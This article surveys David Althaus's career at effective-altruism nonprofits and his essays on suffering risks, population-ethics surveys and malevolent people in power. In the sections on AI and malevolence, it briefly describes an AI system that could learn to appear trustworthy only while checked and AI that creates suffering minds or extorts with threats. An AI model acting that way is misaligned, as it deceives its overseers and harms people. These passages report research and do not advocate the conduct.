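# David Althaus: career and research on long-term risks

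## Training, employers and co-authors

David Althaus researches and writes about ways the long-term future could go very badly. His main subjects are suffering on a vast scale, cruel or callous people in positions of power, and ideological fanaticism. His documented career has been at a small group of nonprofits with roots in Switzerland and Germany, and by 2025 he seems to have taken up grantmaking alongside research.

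The team pages and registers of these nonprofits list no degree, university or field of study for Althaus, and no job titles apart from his seats on two boards. This section has to rely on author lines, board lists and his own forum comments, so some dates below are approximate.

| Date | Organisation | Role | Main publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Foundational Research Institute | Author; job title not public | Essay on suffering risks, with Lukas Gloor |
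| April 2020 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Researcher; exact title not public | Essay on malevolent people in power, with Tobias Baumann |
| Late 2020 | Center on Long-Term Risk | As above | Forecasting proposal, with Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Until December 2021 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Board member | |
| 2022 | | | Study of population ethics, with Lucius Caviola and others |
| December 2024 | Effective Altruism Foundation | President when liquidation began; start date not public | |
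| About 2025 | Macroscopic Ventures (inferred) | Grantmaking; title not public | |
| 2025 or later | | | Essay on ideological fanaticism, with Clare Harris and others |

### Effective altruism and longtermism

All of these organisations belong to effective altruism, which Caviola describes as a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to benefit others. The movement's central organisations date from the 2000s and 2010s, but *History of effective altruism*, an entry on the EA Forum, its main discussion site, traces some of its ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality".

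Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually argue that far more beings may live in the future than are alive today, so even a small change in how that future goes could matter enormously. Many longtermists work on existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Althaus's employers instead concentrated on suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, far more than has existed on Earth. This focus comes most naturally to people who hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering.

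### From a Swiss foundation to a London research group

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) grew out of two Swiss associations. According to EAF, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later. EAF's charter commits it to improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, which it interpreted broadly. Its staff persuaded professional poker players to give more than $14 million to charities, at a cost of a little over $500,000. They also launched a ballot initiative that led the city of Zurich to raise its development budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. They started other projects, such as the animal-advocacy group Sentience Politics, and then spun them off.

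The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). It accounted for 6.5% of the group's spending in 2015, when about two thirds of the money went to other charities as grants. In 2016, the year Althaus and Gloor published their essay on suffering risks, EAF's board gave FRI half of the CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations. By the end of 2018 this research had become EAF's main focus, which it described as the worst risks of astronomical suffering from advanced artificial intelligence. EAF was also handing most of its community-building in the German-speaking countries to other groups. A very small number of donors supplied 80% of its funding.

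In late 2019 the staff moved from Berlin to London, and in early 2020 they put the s-risk work of EAF and FRI under one new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). They now thought the FRI name was too grand for its research, and people kept confusing EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation in Britain. EAF says it founded CLR in 2013, which includes the years under the FRI name.

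CLR became an independent charity in late 2021. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), based in Switzerland, continued to collect donations for it, and supporting CLR was EAF's largest programme in 2022. After that, EAF had little left to do. It has been in liquidation since 16 December 2024, with Althaus as President and Daniel Kestenholz as liquidator. The presidency is Althaus's clearest formal title on record, but it is a board seat at a foundation that was winding down, so it is probably weak evidence of how he spent his working time.

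### Research at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* indicates that Althaus was on its research staff. Its list of the year's public research gives affiliations in brackets for outside authors, such as Baumann (Center for Reducing Suffering), but none for Althaus or the CLR researcher Jesse Clifton.

The April 2020 essay on malevolent people in power, which Althaus co-wrote, changed CLR's programme. CLR's main work remained conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems, but malevolence became its second focus area for 2021. According to the review, the essay created "a novel cause area" for CLR and others. CLR's plans for the area were tentative. Staff first wanted to learn about the relevant science, technologies and policy levers, to find out how important malevolence was compared with their existing priorities. They also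 planned technical work on how an AI system could come to prefer creating suffering without any malevolent human involved. They held back on grants until they understood the field better. At the end of 2021, CLR reported less progress on malevolence than it had hoped for.

One of the two research agendas on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* pages for 2026 concerns the "personas" of language models, including malicious ones, and how training on a narrow task can bring them out. It is hard to tell from outside the organization whether that agenda grew out of the 2020 essay or only resembles it.

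Late in 2020 Althaus and Kokotajlo published "Incentivizing forecasting via social media". Most people will never visit a dedicated forecasting site, so the two proposed bringing forecasting to the platforms people already use. A social network would suggest questions related to a user's post or to a trending topic, and it would give more visibility to users whose forecasts had proved more accurate than average. If that worked, people who confidently posted falsehoods would lose some reach, and public debate might regain a shared sense of reality. The idea fitted CLR's interests, since its staff were then considering political polarisation and collective epistemic breakdown as new areas to explore. Its obvious weakness is that the platforms' owners have to want it. Althaus later wrote that changing recommendation algorithms to promote truth-seeking would probably do more good than investigative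 journalism, but that it was "almost impossible to pull off for any given individual" other than someone like Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

Althaus also studied population ethics with Caviola during the same period. He later wrote, in a forum discussion of neglected causes, that he had probably spent too much time on "lab universes" and on descriptive population ethics, the empirical study of how people judge the size and welfare of populations. He attributed this to a weakness for worldviews in which he could have a great deal of impact.

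Althaus has almost certainly left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He sat on its board until December 2021, when Jonas Vollmer replaced him. A version of CLR's *Team* page that names the 2026 summer fellows does not list him among the staff, trustees or advisers. An older version, which lists the 2023 research fellows, does not include him either. He therefore left several years ago, though CLR gives no date.

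### Macroscopic Ventures

A forum comment is the best clue to what Althaus did next. Replying to someone whose email had gone missing, he wrote that "as stated on our website, we planned to give around $30m this year". He added that the total might be closer to $40 million, and that annual giving could exceed $100 million in the coming years. He did not name the organisation. "This year" is most likely 2025, because in an earlier comment he had discussed a book on Joe Biden's cognitive decline that was published that year.

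Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit funder, fits this description closely. It gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry. In its profile on the jobs site Idealist, it reports up to $100 million a year in grants and investments and a team of 14. It lists "reducing risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors" among its areas of work. Few funders list such an area, which combines the subjects of Althaus's two best-known essays. The forum entry cites the malevolence essay as further reading.

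Althaus very likely works for Macroscopic Ventures, or did in 2025, but this is an inference. The main evidence is the comment about "our website", since the match in subject matter could also arise if people at the funder had read his essays and agreed with them. His title there, his starting date and his say over grants are unknown.

The funder has changed its name twice. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry, it began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets. In 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, and $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on the same theme under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Its other past grantees include the Institute for Law and AI, a New York University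 programme on the ethics of nonhuman minds, and CLR. Besides the work on fanatical and malevolent actors, it now aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and to improve the welfare of AI systems and animals. It sees compute governance (control over the specialised chips that AI needs) and information security as ways to keep dangerous people from misusing AI.

Macroscopic also invested in the first two large funding rounds (Series A and Series B) of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The size of the stake is not public, but Anthropic's value has since risen many times over, which may help explain how a fund with $200 million in 2022 can now plan for $100 million a year. The investment also gives a funder concerned with the dangers of advanced AI a financial interest in one of the companies building it.

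Macroscopic has close ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), so a move from one to the other is unsurprising. By 2020 CLR staff were advising the new fund on its grants, and the fund had committed to pay what CLR called roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. In 2021 it gave CLR about $1.24 million, and CLR's managers warned that they might struggle to keep operations at the same level without it. The two organisations also have people in common. Vollmer co-founded both. Stefan Torges, a former co-director of EAF who is now a CLR trustee, was Managing Director at Macroscopic, where he oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants, according to Forethought's *Stefan Torges* page. Because the organisations are so closely connected, one's interest in a topic, including malevolence and fanaticism, is weak evidence that outsiders share it.

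### The co-authors

Lukas Gloor, who wrote the suffering-risk essay with Althaus, worked at FRI and then at CLR. While at CLR in 2020, he was publishing a series of posts on moral anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts. He is no longer on CLR's team page, and his current job is unclear.

Tobias Baumann, co-author of the malevolence essay, works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group with a focus close to CLR's, and is also a CLR trustee. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page, he once traded for Jane Street Capital and did research on cooperative AI at University College London. He also wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, a book on how to prevent s-risks.

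Lucius Caviola, a moral psychologist with a doctorate from Oxford, co-founded EAF and used to direct it. He studies how people give to charity, value animals and think about humanity's future. The older CLR team page lists him at Harvard University, but this may be out of date.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined CLR in 2020 and became a Lead Researcher there. He then worked on policy and governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He still advises CLR.

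Clare Harris co-wrote the fanaticism essay with Althaus and others. In reply to a reader who had questioned the figures, Althaus said that she analysed the survey behind the essay and wrote the supplementary materials.

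## Suffering risks and population ethics: work with Gloor and Caviola

Althaus and Gloor argued for working on s-risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which they last revised in 2019. They thought that people who discuss humanity's long-term future tend to picture either extinction or utopia, which leaves out futures in which humanity, or something it has built, survives and spreads, and suffering spreads with it.

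### What counts as an s-risk

Althaus and Gloor object that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk groups events that kill everyone with events that create vast suffering. They therefore treat s-risks as a separate category. They judge whether an amount of suffering is cosmically "significant" by comparing it with the future suffering that people should expect and could influence.

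Their example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Roughly 10^11 humans have ever lived, so the event is an s-risk because it would create about a hundred trillion unhappy beings for every human in history. But it is not an x-risk, since the happy beings would still outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one and civilisation would keep nearly all of its potential. A painless catastrophe that killed everyone tomorrow would be an existential catastrophe with no astronomical suffering. An AI system that killed humanity and then filled other star systems with suffering minds would be both an x-risk and an s-risk.

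Oddly, when measured against expected suffering, another 10^25 unhappy beings might not count if people already expected 10^30 whom they could help, because the addition would be only one part in 100,000. Baumann's later definition avoids this by measuring against all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Althaus now uses the same baseline. In a forum reply, Althaus wrote that the suffering of wild animals is not an s-risk at its present scale, though it could become one if someone spread it to other star systems.

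### The argument

Althaus and Gloor start from the premise that survival does not guarantee a good future, which few people would dispute. They point to factory farming, where better technology has meant more suffering for animals. Space colonisation raises the stakes, because a civilisation spread across many star systems could contain far more minds than have ever existed, and its mistakes would be correspondingly large. A classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, can accept all of this, so the argument does not require suffering-focused ethics.

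Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures. A few tickets are utopias, others mix great happiness with serious suffering, and some are terrible. Reducing extinction risk is good by a person's own values only if the amount of happiness they expect per unit of suffering is higher than their "normative exchange rate", which is the amount of happiness it takes to make up for a unit of suffering.

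Suppose someone expects the future to contain 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If she thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering, the future is well worth having. If she thinks it takes 100, the future is worse than nothing, and she should try to prevent the worst outcomes instead of making humanity's survival more likely. Her suffering-focused ethics leads to this conclusion, although someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could also reach it by being very pessimistic about the future.

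Counting happiness and suffering symmetrically, Althaus and Gloor think the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is above one, and plausibly quite a bit higher. But they add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios, so the median future is less likely to be positive. Some well-known effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1, which Althaus and Gloor consider far too high given how little anyone knows. They suspect wishful thinking, noting that contemplating vast suffering every day is demotivating, while working towards a utopia is inspiring.

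They think these psychological factors also help explain why so few people work on s-risks. They knew of no organisation but their own that focused mainly on s-risks, so they inferred that easy opportunities to reduce them probably remained. Baumann's Center for Reducing Suffering now works on s-risks too.

### Artificial intelligence and the recommendations

Althaus and Gloor describe how smarter-than-human AI could cause suffering, a possibility often overlooked in discussions that assumed it would bring either utopia or extinction. An AI system that was indifferent to suffering might build worker robots or simulate ancestral Earths for scientific purposes, and some of the resulting minds might suffer. It would create them for even the slightest benefit to its goals. Althaus and Gloor cite natural selection as a precedent because it produced enormous misery among wild animals without aiming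 at it. In a conflict with a compassionate opponent, a ruthless side could also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions. Humans could cause such outcomes too, if malevolent people or dangerous ideologies came to power.

Their main practical recommendation is "worst-case AI safety", which means designing AI systems to make the worst failures less likely, instead of relying entirely on getting AI exactly right. They also call for research into other ways to prevent s-risks.

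Althaus and Gloor ask people with suffering-focused values to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction. Some projects, such as making the world more stable, serve both groups, but others may not. Disaster shelters, for example, might help humanity survive a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild with worse values and more dangerous arms races. Althaus and Gloor think that people who are unsure which moral view is right should hold a kind of "moral parliament", in which suffering reduction would get many votes without deciding everything.

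### Objections

One objection is that these scenarios are too speculative to act on. Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of them has to happen. Twenty independent scenarios with a 1% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one. But the scenarios are not independent, because many of them require large-scale space colonisation or artificial minds that can suffer. If either is impossible, many of the scenarios are ruled out at once.

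Althaus and Gloor concede that there may also be many ways to create happiness by accident. But they think humans value only a narrow range of things, so a process that ignores human values is more likely to produce something awful than something wonderful. They give the example of a "Boltzmann brain", a mind that forms by chance and exists for a moment. Many people would not care much whether it felt a few seconds of bliss, but might care a lot if it were in agony. This reply is most persuasive to readers who already give suffering extra weight.

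It is also doubtful whether anyone can influence such distant outcomes. Althaus and Gloor argue that creating a wonderful future is like hitting a bullseye, while avoiding a whole class of terrible futures could be easier. That is plausible, but it only shows that more outcomes would count as success. They don't estimate how much any project would reduce the risk.

The deepest disagreement is over the moral weight of suffering. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher affiliated with Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, writes on his website that happiness can never counterbalance suffering and that the best possible population size is zero. Most people will reject this, but his more recent argument in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (2025) does not depend on it. That argument starts from the ethics of imposing risks on others.

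Knutsson compares two drivers. One slightly endangers pedestrians by speeding an injured passenger to hospital to prevent chronic pain. The other endangers them just as much to make someone's pleasure more intense. Only the first seems justified, because the second imposes a risk of great harm for a "pure benefit", one that reduces nothing bad. Knutsson thinks that colonising space to create happy lives resembles the second case. Future victims cannot consent, and they would not be the ones who benefit, since a terrible future and a wonderful one would almost certainly contain different individuals. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that do not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

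The argument is strongest against reckless expansion. It is weaker against preventing extinction in general, because extinction would probably kill billions of people who do not consent to that either. Knutsson counts those deaths as disasters but, unlike his opponents, sees no further loss in the absence of future happy people.

He expects the main objection to s-risk work to be opportunity cost, since the same effort could help people and animals who are suffering now. He does not think this defeats the case for s-risk work, but he wants significant resources to go toward relieving present suffering as well. He suggests looking for projects that address both, such as helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences and discourage future wars.

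### Measuring how people weigh suffering

Althaus spent several years studying how people actually weigh happiness against suffering, an empirical question distinct from how they should weigh them. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018), he named the two quantities from the 2016 essay. A person's N-ratio is how much more important she thinks it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Her E-ratio is how much good she expects in the future for each unit of bad. The more her E-ratio exceeds her N-ratio, the more she should favour preventing extinction. If her N-ratio is higher, reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the quality of the future becomes more attractive.

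To estimate N-ratios, Althaus proposed asking people questions such as how many people, at minimum, would have to live in a utopia for them to create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. He imagined a few hundred effective altruists answering thirty questions of this kind. If people who gave high numbers to some questions also gave high numbers to the rest, that would suggest that each person has something like a general N-ratio. The effective altruism movement could use the results to divide its resources and find compromises between people with different values.

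He also had a more unusual motive, based on an idea from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld had proposed that, if the universe or multiverse contains many agents who reason alike, then by respecting the others' values, each agent can make it more likely that they respect its own. Acting on this idea requires some knowledge of what those agents want, and Althaus thought surveying humans was a promising way to get it. He invited unconvinced readers to skip that part.

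Althaus acknowledged the weaknesses of such a survey. A person might accept a week of depression for an hour of flourishing but demand many years of flourishing for a minute of torture, so a single ratio could be misleading. Answers would depend on wording and could change within weeks. Many respondents would simply guess at their numbers, though he thought this was still often better than guessing at the whole decision.

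### The experiments with Caviola

The published study addressed less ambitious questions and surveyed the general public instead of effective altruists. For *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with American participants. Caviola conceived the project, and he and Althaus collected and analysed the data. Their co-authors were the philosopher Andreas Mogensen and the psychologist Geoffrey Goodwin, and the Center on Long-Term Risk paid for part of the study. The abstract gives 5,776 participants in total, but the counts for the individual studies add up to 4,776 recruits, and the team analysed data from 4,191 of them.

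| Study | Participants analysed | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 474 | How much extreme happiness makes a world with extreme suffering better than no world |
| 1b | 356 | The same, with mild or extreme feelings |
| 1c | 278 | The same, with happiness and suffering equally intense |
| 2a | 157 | Adding one very happy or very unhappy person to a world of a million neutral people |
| 2b | 369 | Adding one such person to an empty world or a world of 10 billion |
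| 3a | 789 | Small against large populations with the same average welfare |
| 3b | 825 | Small against large populations with the same total welfare |
| 3c | 461 | A better average against a better total |
| 3d | 482 | Adding people who are less happy, or less unhappy, than the rest |

Participants on average gave suffering more weight than happiness. In Study 1a, the happy people felt something like falling in love, and the unhappy people felt something like torture. Participants wanted about 76% of the population to be happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one, before they would call the world better than nothing. They gave almost the same answer about the share of happy time within a single life.

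Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in Study 1c participants had to accept that an hour of the good experience exactly cancelled an hour of the bad one. The average required share fell to about 62%, but answers were split. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, in line with classical utilitarianism.

Even this smaller asymmetry may come from the wording. David Reinstein summarised two evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, pointed out that the researchers asked only when a world becomes positive. If they had asked when it becomes negative, participants might have required a large majority of unhappy people. That would mean participants weigh happiness and suffering equally and treat worlds near the middle as neither good nor bad. The experiments cannot rule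 this out, but testing it would be inexpensive.

**Creating new people.** Many philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person is morally neutral. This view, together with the view that creating a miserable person is bad, is known as the procreation asymmetry. Participants disagreed with it, rating the addition of a very happy person at 5.06 and that of a very unhappy person at 3.08 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change. Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy person to matter more, but the two effects were about equally strong. The pattern held in Study 2b, with stronger ratings for the empty world.

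The symmetry disappeared when participants compared whole populations in Study 3a. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but 1 billion to 10 billion. They always preferred the smaller population of unhappy people, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Caviola and colleagues had told them to assume that overpopulation was not a problem, but some still worried about it in their comments.

An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears had also found little support for the procreation asymmetry. In *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, Aaron (2022) argues that confounding factors invalidate that survey. Bruers has only weak confidence in the newer result because he expects answers to depend on which other populations are available as options.

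Participants cared about both the average and the total welfare of a population. When the average was the same, they preferred more happy people (up to a point) and fewer unhappy ones. When the total was the same, they preferred the better average. When the two conflicted, they often chose the population with the better average. For example, they preferred 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to a billion people at level 50, even though the larger population has 500,000 times as much total happiness. They were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at level 100 and 100,000 people at level 70.

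In Study 3d, participants compared a world of 1,000 people at level -100, the worst suffering imaginable, with a world containing the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at level -90. They tended to prefer the second world, which has higher average welfare but nearly twice as much suffering. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than the rest, participants said it was bad. Across Studies 3c and 3d, instructions to think carefully moved answers slightly towards total welfare.

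The other, anonymous evaluator wondered whether some of these answers were random. In Study 3b, only 35% of participants in the happiness condition, and about a quarter in the suffering condition, could work out a population's total welfare. But the results looked the same when Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who made a mistake, so confusion about the arithmetic is probably not the main explanation.

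### What such findings can show

Surveys like these cannot settle what is right. Most participants had probably never thought about the questions, and their answers contradict one another. The anonymous evaluator added that an average of conflicting moral views may not be anyone's view. Reinstein called the paper a strong start but wanted replications with samples from around the world and had found no follow-up studies.

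Caviola and colleagues agree that nobody should draw moral conclusions directly from the results, but they think psychology can help show which intuitions, including those of philosophers, come from unreliable shortcuts. The preference for adding people at level -90 is a good candidate, since participants rejected the principle behind it when they saw it stated plainly. Surveys can also inform compromises between groups, as Althaus had hoped, because that only requires knowing what people value.

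The results give the 2016 essay modest support. The average participant gave suffering extra weight, but someone with an exchange rate between 1.5 and 3 could still support preventing extinction if she expected ten times as much happiness as suffering. Rates may be higher when people have to act. In preliminary studies, participants demanded more happiness before they would push a button to create a world than when they only had to judge it. Decisions about the long-term future are closer to pushing the button. In an older pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, all 14 participants refused to cause one person a minute of intense pain so that ten others could have a minute of similar pleasure, and 13 said that no number of people would be enough. That sample is far too small to rely on.

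Althaus later wrote that he had probably spent too much time on this research. He explained that neglected topics are appealing because they are often more intellectually interesting, especially to contrarian people, and that one can end up working on the most "fringe and galaxy-brained topics imaginable". He also suspected himself of a "silver bullet worldview bias", which he linked to how much of his sense of meaning and self-worth comes from the good he believes he does. He did not mention s-risks, although he and Gloor had given neglectedness as one of their main reasons for working on them.

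## Malevolent people in power: work with Baumann

In 2016 Althaus and Gloor only briefly mentioned malevolent rulers, as one of several possible causes of vast suffering. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is entirely about them. It argues that some people are far more callous or cruel than most, that such people often gain power, and that advanced technology could let one of them do permanent harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk funded Althaus's work on the essay and later made malevolence one of its focus areas.

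### What malevolence means

The essay builds on four personality traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Machiavellianism is a habit of manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. Narcissism involves an inflated sense of self-importance and an excessive need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, lack of guilt, boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

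These traits tend to occur together. In *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues pooled earlier studies of the first three traits and found that they overlap substantially and are somewhat more common in men. Other psychologists have proposed that a single "dark factor" underlies all such traits, much as general intelligence is thought to underlie scores on different mental tests.

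Althaus and Baumann treat malevolence as a continuum, like extraversion or intelligence. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but very few would enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to stay in power. They call people at this far end "malevolent", meaning that they show clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark tetrad traits. No natural line separates these people from everyone else, so any test needs a chosen cutoff.

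The standard measures were also designed for other purposes. A common psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who scores high on the first group but low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because self-control helps a person avoid detection. Such people seldom end up in prison or therapy, where researchers find many of their subjects.

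### From cruelty to permanent rule

Besides Hitler, Stalin and Mao, Althaus and Baumann name Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Kim Il-sung and several other dictators who clearly showed malevolent traits. They also cite studies suggesting that people with such traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. That would make sense if these people want power more than others do and will do more to get it. In a revolution, someone reluctant to betray or kill rivals is at a serious disadvantage.

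Besides the harm these rulers did, the essay describes signs of their personal cruelty. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Hitler had the 1944 plotters hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. It is hard to see what political purpose the repeated viewings served, though public terror can serve one.

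Death has so far limited how long any tyrant can rule. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had controlled an obedient, advanced AI system and could have uploaded his mind to a computer. He might have ruled the world forever, with nobody left to restrain him. This would be both an existential risk and an s-risk. Because the scenario requires an AI that does what its controller intends, making AI systems obedient would not prevent it.

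Malevolent leaders could do great damage without ruling forever. The head of an AI project might ignore warning signs, or a ruler who is comfortable making threats might turn a dispute into a catastrophic war. Such leaders could also spread extremism, increase corruption and weaken trust in institutions. Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence for these broader effects as fairly weak.

### Personality or circumstances?

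The historical evidence is less conclusive than it looks. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice more signs of malevolence in rulers who killed millions than in rulers who did good. Power may also have made some of the murderous rulers more malevolent. The instability that helps ruthless people rise can also lead to mass violence whoever is in charge.

Their best evidence is a comparison of leaders in similar positions. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius also held great power and pursued relatively beneficial policies. In the Soviet comparison, the ideology and the ruling party were roughly constant, but circumstances differed. The men around Khrushchev had lived through Stalin's purges and had good reason to want a leader who would not repeat them.

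In an online discussion of the essay's 2024 follow-up, one of its authors gave the example of King Leopold II, whose personal rule over the Congo was so brutal that the public outcry led Belgium to take the territory from him. The author said other colonial regimes exploited people too, but some of their administrators were less cruel. A reader replied that British rule had also brought mass death, including repeated famines in India, and that colonialism lasted as long as it was profitable.

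On the EA Forum, another reader argued that institutions explain more than personality does. He cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that dictators survive by rewarding the few people whose support they need. Purging officers or splitting up the army can protect a dictator against a coup, whatever his character. That explains violence against generals well, but not the killing of millions of ordinary people.

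The same reader pointed out that torture is more common in dictatorships with several legal parties, which would be odd if torture mostly reflected the ruler's sadism. But the difference is small. In data on 109 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996, the average torture score was 3.1 with multiple parties and 2.8 without them. Scores varied much more than that within each group, so other causes, including personality, could explain much of the variation.

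Personality probably made some atrocities worse, but nobody can say by how much. Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered more. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people already oppose such ideologies or work for political stability and the rule of law. They also think malevolent people are more likely to adopt dangerous ideologies.

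### Testing for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann most fully develop a proposal for a test of malevolence that people cannot easily cheat. Current tests mostly use questionnaires and interviews, in which a clever person can lie. Experienced politicians can also be bad judges of character. Churchill, for example, trusted Stalin, remarking that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin.

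Private suspicion is often not enough to stop someone. Accusing a powerful person is dangerous, and others can dismiss the accusation as slander. If the public trusted a test and expected leaders to take it, everyone would have the same evidence.

Althaus and Baumann consider several kinds of test for malevolence. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might show whether someone feels pleasure or distress at the sight of suffering. Scans would be harder to fake, but they would need a lot of scientific progress, and researchers would have to calibrate them on known cases. Most known cases are people with a diagnosis, who are probably unlike the disciplined people the test is meant to catch.

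Even a good test would produce many false alarms, because extreme malevolence is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people apply for powerful jobs and 20 of them are highly malevolent. A test that catches 90% of the malevolent applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 18 malevolent applicants and 49 others.

| | Malevolent | Not malevolent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
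| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged applicants, or 27%, are malevolent. If the malevolent applicants hide it well and the test catches only 30% of them, it flags 6 of them along with the same 49 harmless people, and the share falls to 11%. A second test would help if it made different mistakes, but a person who can fool one interviewer can probably fool another.

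Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Turning down 49 harmless applicants for jobs with control over nuclear weapons may be justified if it also stops 18 dangerous ones. Publicly calling those 49 people malevolent would be much worse. In the forum discussion, one of the essay's authors said that results should generally stay private and be used only to keep people out of highly influential positions.

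It is also unclear who would agree to use such a test. Voters cannot force a candidate to take one, and some voters like ruthless leaders. Companies may be easier to persuade. In 1985, before the law changed in 1988, American employers gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests, even though people can learn to beat them. Althaus and Baumann compare their idea to top-secret security clearance, which people accept for sensitive jobs even though it is intrusive. But clearance seems to screen mostly for impulsive behaviour such as crime and drug use, so it could easily miss a careful manipulator.

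### Political safeguards

Political reforms could make it harder for malevolent people to gain power, or limit what they can do in office. Althaus and Baumann suggest promoting democracy, reducing instability and polarisation, and electing more women, since dark traits are more common in men. They concede that people have probably found many of the best measures, such as the separation of powers. This weakens their claim that the problem is neglected, because courts and constitutions restrain malevolent rulers even if nobody designed them with personality traits in mind.

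Althaus later became more optimistic about ordinary measures of this kind and less optimistic about technological ones. In a forum comment he favoured investigative journalism, prizes or legal funding for whistleblowers, and workshops on how to recognise and deal with malevolent people. He thought journalism might matter most before a party has settled on a candidate, because party loyalty makes voters harder to persuade afterwards. These measures also avoid much of the testing problem, since they rely on what someone has done rather than on an assessment of their character.

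### AI and brain emulation

Some plans for making AI safe use human feedback to guide increasingly capable systems. The people giving the feedback could have great influence over the future, so Althaus and Baumann want to make sure they are not malevolent. A reliable test for malevolence would make this easier, but none exists yet.

AI systems might also develop something like malevolence without learning it from anyone. Psychopathy and sadism probably evolved in humans because they were sometimes useful, and a training environment that rewards ruthlessness could have a similar effect on AI. Developers should therefore reward cooperation and trustworthiness. But a system could learn to appear trustworthy only while someone is checking, as a manipulative person might. It is also unclear how far human personality research applies to AI.

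Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which such copies dominate the economy because they outcompete biological people. The first few people copied could then shape a whole civilisation, so screening them might be unusually valuable. But competition among the copies could still favour ruthlessness later.

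### Genetic selection

The most controversial part of the essay concerns technologies that could change the genes of future people. Althaus and Baumann say they do not advocate genetic enhancement. They argue that if people start selecting embryos or editing genes, it will be important to select against malevolent traits, especially if the same technology produces extraordinarily intelligent people.

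They estimate that genes account for roughly 30–50% of the differences in adult personality, and the family environment that siblings share for about 5–25%. Parents could, for example, avoid embryos whose genetic scores for dark traits are above the 99th percentile, with the aim of making extreme cases rarer while barely changing the average. Althaus and Baumann propose more research into the genetics of these traits, perhaps through personal genomics companies, and suggest that sperm banks could screen donors.

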